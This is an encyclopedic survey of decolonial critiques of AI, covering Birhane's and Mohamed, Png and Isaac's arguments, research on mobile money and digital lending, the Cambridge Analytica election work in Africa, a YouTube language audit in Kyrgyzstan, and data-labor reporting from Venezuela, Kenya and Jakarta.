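# Algorithmic coloniality and decolonial critiques of AI

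## Coloniality, and Birhane's argument about imported AI in Africa

Decolonial critics of artificial intelligence argue that the way AI is made and spread repeats patterns of power left by colonial rule. They point to the flow of data and cheap labor from the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and Oceania, most of them former colonies) to a few rich centers, and to the return of AI systems built on assumptions made in those centers. Two papers published in 2020 gave the argument its main forms, and both take their vocabulary from older writing about empire.

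Colonialism is the rule of one country over another people's land, labor and institutions for the ruler's benefit. Coloniality refers to the patterns of power, knowledge and hierarchy that persist after independence. An independent country may, for example, still teach its children in the former ruler's language, from a curriculum that treats the former ruler's learning as the standard. Decolonial work tries to expose and undo these patterns. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) draws on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who argued that coloniality works through control of four areas: authority, economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge, which includes how people come to see themselves.

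Mohamed and colleagues also use two older terms, "metropole" for the center that holds power and sets the rules, and "periphery" for the places subject to it. They suggest that technology corporations now act as metropoles, with consumers and civil society at the periphery. Their own term, "algorithmic coloniality", means coloniality in algorithms. They warn that careless use of "metropole" and "periphery" reduces real lives to "the West and the rest".

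Data colonialism is a broader thesis. Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, argue that turning human life into data for profit is a seizure of resources on a par with the land seizures that began historical colonialism. An earlier proposal used the term as a metaphor, but Couldry and Mejias mean it literally, as a new stage of colonialism. They grant that physical violence plays a smaller part in this stage and that it has two poles, China and the West.

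### From corporate power to perpetual debt

Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral candidate in cognitive science at University College Dublin, made a narrower argument about Africa. It began as *The Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, an essay for the magazine Real Life that she wrote after a technology conference in Tangier in June 2019. One of the conference's hosts had invited speakers to publish in its journal, but the editors rejected a version of her essay as too critical. She returned to the theme that year in *Algorithmic Colonization* (2019), an invited talk at a workshop on machine learning for the developing world. The magazine essay is mostly about attitudes, especially the habit of treating data as belonging to whoever grabs it. Birhane added nearly all the cases when she turned the essay into a journal article, *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020).

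Birhane argues that corporations have taken the place of the colonial state, and control of digital infrastructure has taken the place of armed force. In her view, the aim is still to get rich and to dominate, monitor and influence a society's political and cultural life, but the raw material is now human behavior. Lenders in Africa's financial technology sector, for instance, collect people's browsing histories, likes, locations and spending on phone credit, and use this data to decide whether to lend. Talk of a "data rich continent" that firms can "mine" reminds her of colonizers who saw people as material free for the taking.

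Birhane starts with self-declared authority. She draws on a pattern of conquest from Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, in which the invader invents a legal justification, declares a claim, and then builds institutions that make the claim look settled. Facebook announced in 2016 that it was mapping population density across most of Africa using satellite images, population data and computer vision. In Birhane's view, the company had appointed itself an authority on where Africans live and justified this with talk of humanitarian aid and "connecting the unconnected". She doesn't report that the map injured anyone. Her complaint is about who decides what counts as knowledge of a population, which belongs to Quijano's fourth area.

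Birhane also argues that imported tools may suit local conditions poorly. Her main example is breast cancer screening. A 2019 comparison by Eleanor Black and Robyn Richmond found that mammography, which has succeeded in rich countries, does not effectively reduce deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients tend to be younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatment options. Self-examination and examination by a clinician serve women there better. This is persuasive evidence that a medical practice can work well in one region and poorly in another, but mammography is not AI. Birhane uses it to warn about imported health software, for which she has no comparable study.

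Birhane also argues that imported technology impoverishes local development and leaves the continent dependent. According to an article by Knowledge Commons Brasil that she quotes, Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, and local production amounts to add-ons for foreign packages. The figure shows dependence, but it is weaker evidence that imports displaced local software, since it would be the same if Nigerian firms had never had the capital to compete.

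Safaricom, the Kenyan phone company behind the mobile money service M-Pesa, reported a profit of $620 million in 2019 and paid it out as dividends. The British multinational Vodafone held 40% of the shares, the Kenyan government held 35%, and other investors, mostly foreign, held 25%. Tala and Branch, two of the most prominent loan apps in Kenya, operate from California. Birhane sees a colonial arrangement in this, with the beneficiaries at a safe distance, and describes phone lending as a business that profits from the perpetual debt of the poorest.

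Birhane finally considers marginalized people in Kenya, which was planning a national biometric ID. To enroll, people needed papers such as a birth certificate and an existing national ID card, which some ethnic, racial and religious minorities have long had trouble getting. She warns that without the new ID, they would become effectively stateless and would struggle to register a business, find a job or travel.

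Birhane's argument is narrower than her title suggests. She objects to a business model in which large technology companies impose their own values and stifle approaches that do not conform, not to AI itself or even to Western AI. As a better approach, she cites a machine learning model that the Kenyan researcher Wayua and her team built to detect early disease in cassava plants. She would also welcome data that exposed the extent of gender inequality in Ethiopia. The narrower claim is more reasonable but harder to test, because a Western tool that works well under local control is not evidence against it.

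### Cases in which Birhane names no Western company

In the abstract of her 2020 paper, Birhane names Western technology monopolies as the colonizing power, yet in several of her cases she names no Western company. Harare's facial recognition came from China, as the news report in her footnote shows. She presents the biometric ID as the Kenyan state's scheme, without discussing who supplied the technology, and the same state issues the documents that minorities lack. Vumacam, the surveillance firm whose Johannesburg cameras she discusses, is South African.

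Birhane leaves room for an answer early in the paper, where she writes that the line between corporate and government power is fuzzy because the two "intermesh and depend on one another". M-Pesa illustrates this better than anything she cites. As Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere recount in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (2019), the service grew out of a project that Britain's Department for International Development funded in 2000 with a one-million-pound award to Vodafone. So the aid ministry of the former colonial ruler paid a British company to develop a financial service for East Africa, and the Kenyan government came to own a third of the firm that runs it.

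The answer helps less with the other cases. The close ties between states and companies may explain why a government in Harare buys cameras, but they do not make the seller Western. Couldry and Mejias can account for the Chinese supplier, because China is one of their two poles, but this makes their account's connection to the history of European empire much looser. Kenya's ID, as Birhane describes it, looks more like coloniality than algorithmic colonization, because an independent state continues to enforce a ranking of citizens, now using fingerprints. Showing this would require tracing the ranking back to British rule, which Birhane does not try to do.

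This problem applies less to Birhane's 2019 essay. She directs much of her criticism at African start-ups and officials who accept foreign methods without question, and she asks Africans to scrutinize the systems they build themselves.

### Mobile money, digital loans and the poor

Economists have studied part of Birhane's claim about finance, though the best-known study is about sending money rather than borrowing it. M-Pesa lets people deposit cash with a local agent and transfer it by text message. In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, Suri and Jack (2016) estimated that access to M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, 2% of the total, out of extreme poverty.

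They began with a survey of 3,000 households in 2008 and ended with 1,608 in 2014. They had dropped Nairobi along the way, and elsewhere lost 35% of the sample. Because people who choose to use M-Pesa may differ from those who do not, they measured access instead of use: how many more agents had opened within a kilometer of a household between 2008 and 2010. The main equation is

y = a + b·ΔA + f·X + g + e

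Here y is the household's outcome in 2014, ΔA is the change in the number of nearby agents, X is the age and sex of the household head, and e is the error. The term g is a separate constant for each location, so the equation compares households in the same area. The coefficient b is the effect of one more nearby agent.

Among households headed by women, going from no new agents to six was associated with about 18.5% higher consumption per person and a rate of extreme poverty (under $1.25 a day) 9.2 percentage points lower. The rate in the whole sample was 43.3%. The two economists found a gain in consumption growth only among households headed by women; the estimate for those headed by men was slightly negative. They extrapolated the 194,000 figure by applying the coefficients to the average change in agents and scaling up to the number of relevant households in the country. MIT News reported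 that exactly why M-Pesa raised consumption remained unclear.

Bateman and colleagues argue that Suri and Jack ignore small businesses that fail, although almost 46% of small Kenyan firms close within a year. They say Suri and Jack also ignore the customers new traders take from old ones, the growth of debt, the profits that leave the country, and the fact that fast transfers most help people with rich relatives. They add that the study has no control group and that agents may have gone where the money already was.

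The last charge is overstated. Households that gained few agents serve as the comparison, and areas that later gained many had not differed in food consumption beforehand. Because the analysis includes a constant for each location, the result could not arise just from agents moving toward rich towns, though it might arise from agents moving toward richer streets. *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* does find one warning sign in the supplementary tables, where agent growth between 2008 and 2010 was associated with bank account use in 2008. Alinaghi (2019), in *Mobile money, risk sharing, and transaction costs*, reran the analysis from a different paper by the same pair, on how M-Pesa helps families through bad times, and found its results robust, but this does not confirm the poverty figure.

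The objection about displaced traders seems the most damaging. If women with new agents nearby opened stalls and drew customers from neighbors without agents nearby, the neighbors' losses would widen the measured gap and be mistaken for a gain. The study cannot separate such losses from real gains. In Suri and Jack's defense, business failure seems less of a problem, because a stall that opened in 2010 and failed in 2011 would already have affected the family's consumption in 2014, which the survey would have recorded unless the family had dropped out.

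It is unclear whether phone loans trap people in debt. M-Shwari, M-Pesa's sister service, offers instant loans and by 2019 had more than 15 million accounts in Kenya, a country of 50 million people. Bateman and colleagues describe young Kenyans who borrow to gamble and cannot get out of debt. The cleanest test is *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022), for which a digital lender in Nigeria approved some applicants at random, whatever their credit score. After an average of three months, those people reported substantially higher well-being. The trial ruled out large effects in either direction on income, spending, resilience to shocks and women's economic empowerment, and larger loans made no significant difference. These results challenge both the promise that such loans end poverty and Birhane's argument, although any perpetual debt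 would probably take longer than three months to show.

Birhane's claim about where the profit goes is better supported, but it needs two corrections. Her Safaricom figures come from *The curious case of M-Pesa's miraculous poverty reduction powers* (2019), a blog post by the same three critics, and they cover the whole phone company, while M-Pesa brought in just over 31% of its revenue. A good part of the dividend also stayed in Kenya. Of the ordinary dividend of about 50 billion shillings for 2019, the government's 35% share comes to about 17.5 billion, compared with 20 billion for Vodafone. A lender can also profit from poor people without making them poorer, and the trial in Nigeria is consistent with that.

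### How well current AI fits its users in Kenya and Nigeria

Birhane wrote before chatbots reached a mass public, and her evidence of poor fit came from a screening method. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) asked users directly. Alignment usually means training or instructing an AI system to behave according to chosen goals and values. They use "alignment debt" to mean the extra work users must do when a system does not suit their language, culture, connection or need for reliable information.

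They surveyed 411 people, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, whom they recruited through social media advertisements and through university and professional networks. One question asked what challenges or concerns people had with AI tools, and respondents could tick several answers. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds of burden and could score 385 of the respondents.

| Burden | Answers that counted toward it | Share of the 385 |
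|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | Misunderstands my accent or language; lacks cultural awareness; biased; judgmental or rude | 51.9% |
| Infrastructural | Needs a stronger signal; loads slowly | 43.1% |
| Epistemic | Wrong answers; misinformation; shows no sources or reasoning | 33.8% |
| Interaction | Trouble with prompting or being understood | 14.0% |

Connection problems were more common in Kenya (47.0%) than in Nigeria (33.9%), which is a reason not to treat African users as one group. About 85% of respondents said they checked AI answers against another source, usually Google. The share was 91.5% among people with epistemic complaints and 80.8% among the rest.

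Oyemike and colleagues report that every scored user had at least one burden. This is partly because they excluded from scoring the 26 people who had ticked only the privacy item or only "other". The question also encouraged complaints, and there was no comparison group in Europe or America, where people also meet wrong answers and slow pages. The items closest to Birhane's argument are narrower. Of the respondents, 29.0% said AI misunderstood their accent or language and 21.2% said it lacked cultural awareness, which are substantial minorities. Still, 79.3% of the sample used AI every day, so this group finds the tools worth using even though they fit imperfectly.

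The respondents were relatively privileged, however. About 95% were under 35, about 85% had attended college or university, and all already used AI and had an internet connection good enough to complete a 42-question survey. Few were older or spoke little English, and Oyemike and colleagues expect the burden on these groups to be heavier.

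## The "Decolonial AI" framework of Mohamed, Png and Isaac

Birhane wrote mostly about technology already in use or on its way, but Mohamed and colleagues wanted to catch harms earlier. They argue that colonial history can help AI developers foresee whom a system will hurt before anyone deploys it, and they call this use of history "sociotechnical foresight". Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and Marie-Therese Png was at the University of Oxford. All three wrote in a personal capacity. They wrote for the people who build AI, so Mohamed and Isaac were asking their own profession to change how it works.

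Mohamed, Png and Isaac thought existing ethical rules were incomplete. The Asilomar principles of 2017, an early set of AI guidelines, concentrated on autonomous weapons and the safety of very capable future systems, and did not address whose values a system carries. An American algorithm that chose patients for extra medical care shows why this matters. Its designers used past health spending to predict need, and the algorithm turned away Black patients more often than white ones. This could happen without anyone intending it, because health systems wanted to cut costs and the software they bought reflected that priority.

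### Three categories and five sites

Mohamed and colleagues look for "sites of coloniality", meaning structural inequalities that can be placed in a colonial history. They describe five such sites and sort them into three categories.

Algorithmic oppression is the subordination of one social group to another through automated, data-driven systems. It occurs in algorithmic decision-making, and the paper's examples include predictive policing in New Delhi, Kenya's biometric ID, and hate speech detectors that mark Black and queer slang as toxic. Researchers on algorithmic fairness had already studied such cases, mostly with American or European categories of identity. Mohamed, Png and Isaac propose to connect them across countries through the history of race and empire.

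Algorithmic exploitation means that companies or institutions take unfair advantage of people, often those already marginalized, and keep most of the benefit. One site of exploitation is "ghost work", the labeling of training data by people whom AI users never see. Mohamed, Png and Isaac acknowledge that this work provides income and flexibility, though the pay is low, and point out that many of the workers live in former colonies. The other site is beta-testing, which means trying out unfinished software on real users. British colonies once served as laboratories for new medical practices, and Mohamed, Png and Isaac see a parallel in New Zealand, where the government first aimed a predictive tool for child welfare at Māori families.

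Algorithmic dispossession occurs when rules concentrate power, assets or rights in a minority and take them from everyone else. Its two sites are AI governance and international development. In governance, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows, at the 2019 G20 summit because they did not think it reflected their interests. In international development, donors offer AI as a solution to poverty without giving the recipients much say in its design.

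The historical link is much stronger at some of these sites than at others. Māori lost land and self-government to a colonial state, and that state's successor tested the welfare tool on them. The paper gives no colonial history for Singapore's plan to put facial recognition cameras on lampposts, which it also lists. Ghost work falls in between. Companies send labeling to places where labor is cheap, and many of them are former colonies, so the workers would be in much the same places whether colonial rule or present poverty explained the pattern. The paper does cite economic research that ties this poverty to colonial activity.

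### Cambridge Analytica and ethics dumping

Ethics dumping is the export of harmful or unethical research practices to marginalized groups or poorer countries. Mohamed and colleagues call the work of the British political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica a clear example. In their account, the firm developed and tested algorithmic tools during Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. It chose the two countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's.

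More is known about Nigeria. A wealthy Nigerian hired the firm to help re-elect President Goodluck Jonathan, for about £2 million according to the newspaper BusinessDay. According to The Conversation's *How the Nigerian and Kenyan media handled Cambridge Analytica*, the firm worked with outside operatives to get hacked medical and financial information about the challenger, Muhammadu Buhari. It also promoted a graphic video suggesting that Buhari would support the terrorist group Boko Haram. The Nigerian outlet ICIR cites emails, first reported by the Guardian, that describe how two teams arranged the covert campaign at meetings in London, Davos and Abuja. There is no sign that Jonathan, who lost the election, knew of the campaign.

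Cambridge Analytica worked for Uhuru Kenyatta twice in Kenya. Global Voices' *Data and Democracy* (2017) reported that it conducted 47,000 in-person surveys for his 2013 campaign. His party hired it again for 2017, but what it did then is unclear. Privacy International's *Business As Usual?* traced two frightening online campaigns to a different company, Harris Media of the United States. Most Kenyans were not on Facebook, and researchers who had set up several profiles there before the vote saw no sign of targeting. Every profile received the same attacks on the opposition leader, Raila Odinga, they write in The Conversation's *Claims about Cambridge Analytica's role in Africa*.

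The dates also contradict part of the story. Kenya's August 2017 election came after both Britain's referendum on the European Union and Donald Trump's election, so Cambridge Analytica's work on it cannot have been a rehearsal for either. Only the earlier work in Kenya and Nigeria could have been. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), reviewed more than 300,000 documents and concluded that the firm took no part in the referendum beyond some early enquiries. It also found that the firm had built its models mainly from off-the-shelf tools. The whistleblower Christopher Wylie testified that Cambridge Analytica had the Canadian company AggregateIQ target Nigerians with the anti-Buhari video, and AggregateIQ later worked for the Vote Leave campaign. This shows that the campaigns shared a contractor, but not that an algorithm was tested in Africa and then used in Britain.

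The point about weak law is sounder. Kenya had no data protection law when the firm arrived in 2017, as Snopes' *Privacy Advocates Criticize Kenyan Government's Hiring Cambridge Analytica* (2017) noted, and both countries adopted data rules in 2019. The law firm Leigh Day thinks Kenya's act arguably outlawed much of the political targeting that was legal in 2013 and 2017. Still, the firm's methods did not depend on weak law abroad, since the personal data it bought, and took from Facebook, was mainly about American voters.

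Treating this case as regulatory arbitrage, the practice of moving an activity to wherever the rules are loosest, suggests a data law as the remedy. The historical reading also explains why Kenya was vulnerable. African Arguments' *Corporate weaponization of social media platforms threatens democracy* (2020) traces the Kenyan elite's habit of playing ethnic groups against each other to British divide and rule, and notes that targeted campaigns in traditional media had incited violence before. Because a data law does not remove that danger, a developer who knew the history would have had reason to refuse the job even where it was legal. This is the kind of foresight Mohamed and colleagues want.

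They also ask why the firm's conduct drew international attention only after it affected Western democracies. Even Nigerian and Kenyan press coverage followed this pattern. In two Nigerian newspapers, all 31 articles about the firm's Nigerian work appeared after the British and American exposés of March 2018. Two Kenyan papers began their coverage earlier, in May 2017, because by then the firm was famous for its association with Trump and Brexit.

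History is less useful for assigning blame. In 2007, before Cambridge Analytica existed, Kenyan politicians circulated flyers with Odinga's head on the body of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin. Odinga's own coalition hired an American data firm, Aristotle, for the 2017 race, according to The Nation's *In Kenya, Election Manipulation Is a Matter of Life and Death*. "Dumping" suggests that a foreigner leaves something harmful with people who did not ask for it. Here powerful local people paid for it, though the voters had no say.

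### What an engineer would do differently

One of the three tactics Mohamed and colleagues propose is a "critical technical practice", an idea they take from Philip Agre. He wanted AI researchers to examine their own hidden assumptions during technical work instead of leaving criticism to a later review. An engineer working this way on the hospital algorithm would have asked at the start whether spending was a fair stand-in for need. The paper's own example is a study that used AI to look for bias in medicine by comparing deaths and psychiatric readmissions across race, gender and type of insurance.

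"Reverse tutelage" means the center learns from the periphery. Historians have shown that colonized people changed opinion in the ruling country, and Mohamed, Png and Isaac want AI developers to learn similarly from the people their systems affect. They recommend model cards, short documents describing a model's purpose and where it fails. Users affected by one system that scored comments for toxicity exposed its limitations, and its developers documented improvements in later releases. An engineer following this tactic would publish the card, give users a way to report failures, and treat their reports as knowledge about the system.

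Under the third tactic, renewed "affective and political communities", developers should replace benevolence toward users with solidarity, and people affected by a system should be able to contest it and have it reversed. Examples of such communities include Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning community. Of the three tactics, this one gives engineers the least to do, because management usually has the power to withdraw a product.

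Much of this is good practice that people developed without decolonial theory. Mohamed, Png and Isaac concede that a critical viewpoint may not have motivated the inventors of model cards and similar tools. Decolonial theory could add to this by changing which problems researchers choose, and a recent audit of YouTube is a fair test of that.

### An audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan

Kyrgyzstan was part of the Russian Empire and then of the Soviet Union, where schools required Russian and careers depended on it. People there still disagree about whether to call Soviet rule colonial. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) started from a complaint the researchers heard during about eight months with 15 Kyrgyz families in Bishkek, the capital. Parents and other caregivers believed that YouTube was teaching their children to prefer Russian. Of 74 videos the researchers saw children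 watch, 70 were in Russian. One family had blocked popular Russian bloggers, but the children then watched almost everything in English.

To find out what YouTube was recommending, the team wrote programs that behaved like users and ran them on computers in Kyrgyzstan. Students fluent in the relevant languages labeled the 10,741 different videos the programs encountered. Two students judged each video, and a third broke ties.

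In one experiment, researchers opened the YouTube homepage 232 times each in Bishkek and Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. New users in both places saw Russian and Kyrgyz videos about equally often. Russian videos were slightly more common in Kochkor, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

In the next experiment, the team entered popular search terms in both languages. Even with equal numbers of Russian and Kyrgyz searches, the odds of a Russian result were 1.51 times as high for children's topics as for adults', while the odds of a Kyrgyz result were 0.12 times as high. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "TikTok" and "Minecraft", strongly favored Russian, with an odds ratio of 4.81 against Kyrgyz (1 means no difference).

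In the last experiment, programs watched ten videos to establish a viewing preference and then browsed for eight steps. Those that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults kept getting mostly Kyrgyz recommendations. Those that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos also got mostly Kyrgyz recommendations at first, but by the eighth step English videos and videos without words each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones. When a program simulated a shared device by watching Kyrgyz videos as an adult and then as a child, Kyrgyz recommendations remained more common than Russian or English ones throughout.

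Escher and colleagues therefore advise families to share devices and to translate a child's request into Kyrgyz before searching. They also suggest changes for YouTube, such as a language filter and a rule that uses location to interpret words spelled alike. The study comes close to using all three tactics at once. Caregivers supplied the question, the researchers answered it with a technical test, and the result gave caregivers something specific to campaign for. An engineer at YouTube could build the filter, but the company is free to ignore the request.

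The results support the parents' fear of losing Kyrgyz better than they support the "empire" of the title, since children who started with Kyrgyz drifted toward English and wordless videos. The cause is also uncertain. A shortage of Kyrgyz material cannot be the whole explanation, because two channels alone have more than 1,300 hours of Kyrgyz videos for children. But the team lists popularity as a possible mechanism, and if most children in the country click on Russian cartoons, a system that relies on clicks would recommend them. This can still count as coloniality, which includes hierarchies that persist without anyone enforcing them. "Amplification" is a stronger claim, and proving it would require knowing what the children would watch without the recommendations.

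The team also tried the audit in Algeria, a former French colony, expecting French videos, but YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran. Escher and colleagues reasonably conclude that researchers need local knowledge before they design such a test. The result also contradicts the expectation that recommendations follow the old imperial language.

### Binaries, extraction and knowledge

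An American platform that spreads Russian in Central Asia does not fit a simple division into one center and one periphery. Mohamed and colleagues warned against that division, and India does not fit it in their own examples. It appears as a periphery when it refuses to sign the Osaka Track, but as the ruling power when police in New Delhi use predictive software on its citizens. They recommend "contrapuntal analysis", Edward Said's method of reading the histories of rulers and ruled together, but do not apply it to India.

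Densua Mumford, a scholar of international relations, raised a different objection in 2022, against Couldry and Mejias's idea of data colonialism. Muldoon and Wu (2023) take it up in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*. Mumford argues that data colonialism explains how companies extract a resource but neglects Europe's claim that its own knowledge was objective and valid everywhere, which decolonial thinkers such as Quijano cared about most. That claim had justified the destruction of other ways of knowing. The difference matters in practice because a strict privacy law might stop the extraction of data but leave engineers just as sure that their categories are neutral.

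The "Decolonial AI" framework partly escapes this objection. Mohamed, Png and Isaac write that deciding what counts as valid knowledge is a form of power that AI researchers hold, and they propose reverse tutelage in response. But their five sites are mostly about unfair treatment, cheap labor and unequal bargaining, which a critic could condemn without any theory of knowledge. They do question universal ethics, which they think often generalizes a dominant outlook, and they note criticism that principles such as beneficence and justice miss the lives of under-represented groups. They prefer pluralism and dialogue between cultures. Yet they also want AI to conform better to "established ethical principles", and Mumford could fairly ask how this fits with their pluralism. The practical emphasis may suit engineers, who can produce a model card more easily than a new theory of objectivity.

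Muldoon and Wu try to connect labor and knowledge. They use Quijano's "colonial matrix of power", his name for the four linked areas of colonial control, and concentrate on the economy and knowledge. In Quijano's history, race connected the two. Colonizers presented racial ranks as scientific fact and used them to justify a division of labor that gave wages and official posts to white people and imposed slavery or serfdom on others.

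Muldoon and Wu see a similar arrangement in AI. Well-paid software jobs cluster in rich Western countries, while mining and much of the data labeling happen elsewhere. Companies then present the finished system as intelligent and impartial, which is easier if the public does not see the people who labeled its data. The data also has a Western slant. In ImageNet, a collection widely used to train image recognition, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. On this account, better filters and more balanced datasets would not be enough, because the hidden work and the claim to neutrality support each other.

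This answers Mumford more fully than "Decolonial AI" does, and it explains why complaints about labor and complaints about bias so often concern the same companies. But Muldoon and Wu support the two halves of their argument better than the link between them. The ImageNet figures could simply reflect who was posting pictures online, and a company might hide its labelers to protect its marketing, without any theory of whose knowledge counts. China is also hard to fit into their account, because it is both a site of toxic mines and forced labor in the AI supply chain and a leading AI power. They acknowledge that European powers exploited China and that China has since pursued its own expansionism, and they leave how it fits into the matrix to further research.

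## Hao's reporting on data and labor, and whether colonialism is the right name

In April 2022, *MIT Technology Review* published "AI Colonialism", a series of four stories in which the journalist Karen Hao looked for colonial patterns in particular places. She had been reading Couldry and Mejias on data colonialism. Heidi Swart, Andrea Paola Hernández and Nadine Freischlad worked on the series with her, according to Pulitzer Center's *Are AI Technologies Fueling Modern Colonialism?* (2022).

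In her introduction, MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order*, Hao argues that AI enriches a powerful few and impoverishes communities that colonial empires had already impoverished. She also limits the comparison, writing that to claim the AI industry repeats colonial violence would diminish the depth of past traumas. AI companies neither seize land as the conquistadors did nor rely on mass slavery. But she thinks the drive to expand for profit has survived, along with an unspoken idea that some populations can do without a living wage. Because Hao chose places that illustrated this argument, her stories can show that a pattern exists but not how common it is.

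### Private cameras in Johannesburg

Vumacam rents out camera feeds, mostly to private security firms, whose guards in South Africa outnumber police staff by about three to one. By 2022 it had more than 6,600 cameras, including over 5,000 in Johannesburg, according to Pulitzer Center's *South Africa's Private Surveillance Machine Is Fueling a Digital Apartheid* (2022).

Software selects what the guards see. A program called iSentry trains on 100 hours of footage from each camera to learn what is normal there, then flags anything unusual. In the control room the reporters visited, it had flagged a man for running, a woman for texting in a hall and another woman for walking too close to a car. The operator dismissed all three alerts. Another program reads license plates to find wanted cars. Security firms can add a plate to a shared list before anyone has reported a crime. The system deletes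 the plate after 48 hours if it has no police case number, but that rule does not cover the firms' private lists.

The people who can pay for this surveillance are mostly white, while those watched without a say in it are mostly Black. Michael Kwet, who studies South African surveillance at Yale Law School, compares the cameras to passbooks, the internal passports the apartheid government used to restrict Black people's movement in white areas. The comparison has some historical basis. Kwet's *Surveillance in South Africa* describes how American mining interests pushed for a stricter pass system and how American companies later supplied apartheid's computers.

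Vumacam's spokesperson, Cathryn Pearman, calls such criticism propaganda. She denies that the system can carry out mass surveillance and says the company does not use facial recognition. Vumacam credits its cameras with helping in 85 arrests in one commercial district in seven months, but Pearman did not know whether any led to convictions. In 2021, Johannesburg's roads agency refused the company further permits, arguing that the company would spy on the public. The agency lost in court because the judge thought its job was to protect roads, not human rights. The privacy question remained open.

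The racial inequality is clear. In 2015 half the country lived in poverty, and 93% of the poor were Black. But the story gives no figures for how often guards stop Black and white people, which the passbook comparison needs. It is also hard to find a foreign ruler here. Chinese and Swedish companies supplied the cameras, and an engineer at the Swedish one, Axis, said that companies often use South Africa to test technology developed in Europe and America. That supports what Mohamed and colleagues wrote about beta-testing. Still, a man from Johannesburg's security industry runs Vumacam, and South Africans hire it to watch other South Africans, so this is coloniality within one country.

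### Data work in Venezuela and Kenya

Data work is the paid labeling, rating and moderation of material used to train and check AI. Mohamed and colleagues counted this "ghost work" among their sites of coloniality. Demand grew quickly around 2017, when carmakers needed people to mark every pedestrian and tree in video footage for self-driving cars. Venezuela, whose economy was collapsing at the time, had many educated people with internet connections. Hao and Hernández report in *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (MIT Technology Review, 2022) that by mid-2018 an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, and made up 75% of the workforce at each.

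One of their subjects, Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, had trained for Venezuela's oil industry. She moved to Colombia in 2019 and worked in call centers until acute diabetes put her in the hospital. She then labeled data full time for Appen, an Australian company, for about the same pay. She averaged $70 a week in good times, but tasks became scarce as more workers joined. Some weeks she made $6 to $8, below the $10 minimum for withdrawals. Occasionally she made $300 in a few hours. She once missed a $100 task while out for a walk, so she now walks only on weekends. She sleeps beside an alarm that sounds when a task appears.

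The American company Scale AI brought its platform Remotasks to Venezuela in 2019. The next year it began a program that offered selected workers minimum hourly wages and bonuses. It later stopped paying for hours beyond 60 a week, cut the bonuses and, in April 2021, closed the program, telling workers that it had been an experiment. A Scale executive said average pay in Venezuela was a little more than 90 cents an hour. Hernández signed up and earned 11 cents in two hours, but a beginner's first two hours, which include a tutorial, are a poor guide to what experienced workers make.

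Julián Posada, a sociologist at Yale, has studied this workforce in more depth. For his book *Platform Extractivism*, published in October 2026, he interviewed 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, and analyzed web traffic and the instructions that labelers receive. In his interview with Hendrix (2026), *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, he recalls that he was led to Venezuela when a colleague pointed out the surprising number of visits to labeling platforms from there.

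The book's first chapter, which Posada (2026) excerpts in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, opens with a couple, María and Rogelio, who lost their work in Colombia during the pandemic and returned to Venezuela. Their 13-year-old son tried Hive first, labeling cars and roads on an old school computer, and eventually earned 18 cents. Rogelio made just over $2 on his first day. The family's best day was in December 2020, when they made $20. By the summer of 2021 they could not earn the $5 a week Hive required for a payout. They were grateful for the money but could not go on living this way.

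Thirty-eight interviews cannot establish how typical this family was. But Fuentes went through the same rise and fall on a different platform, and Scale's cuts affected everyone in its program, so this was not just one household's bad luck. The family's story ends before ChatGPT was released, so it is better evidence of how the industry found its workers than of what they earn now.

More recent evidence comes from Kenya. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) profiles Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day labeling pornography frame by frame and then worked a second job, writing messages that lonely people received from AI "sex bots". He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Asia is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay, benefits and mental health services, and an end to harsh secrecy agreements. Koebler reports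 that these workers often earn just a few dollars a day, but doesn't give a local wage for comparison.

Before the labelers' association, data workers in Nairobi formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023, as Mathenge recounts in *Data Workers Organizing*. People outside academia and journalism also make the colonial comparison. At a gathering of the labelers' association in early 2026, a speaker named Angela compared today's multinationals to the Imperial British East Africa Company, which ran the territory before the British government took over.

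### Ride-hailing drivers in Jakarta

Motorcycle taxi drivers in Jakarta used to wait for customers on street corners, where they traded news and tips. After Gojek, an Indonesian company, moved the business onto an app, the drivers kept meeting at roadside stalls known as base camps. Apps usually make it hard for workers to organize because they scatter drivers across a city and make them compete for jobs. In Jakarta, the camps and their chat groups counteracted this. Qadri (2023) calls the result "distributed solidarity" in *Algorithmized Not Atomized*.

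Hao and Freischlad describe a driver named Kejo in Pulitzer Center's *The Gig Workers Fighting Back Against the Algorithms* (2022). Through 2016, when Gojek paid generous bonuses, he could earn 700,000 to 800,000 rupiah ($48 to $56) a day. By 2022 he made at most 300,000 ($21) for an afternoon and early evening. Jakarta's minimum wage was 4.6 million rupiah a month, which he could match in 16 days at that rate. But drivers considered accounts like his unusually lucky, and the algorithm penalizes anyone who stops working, even because of illness.

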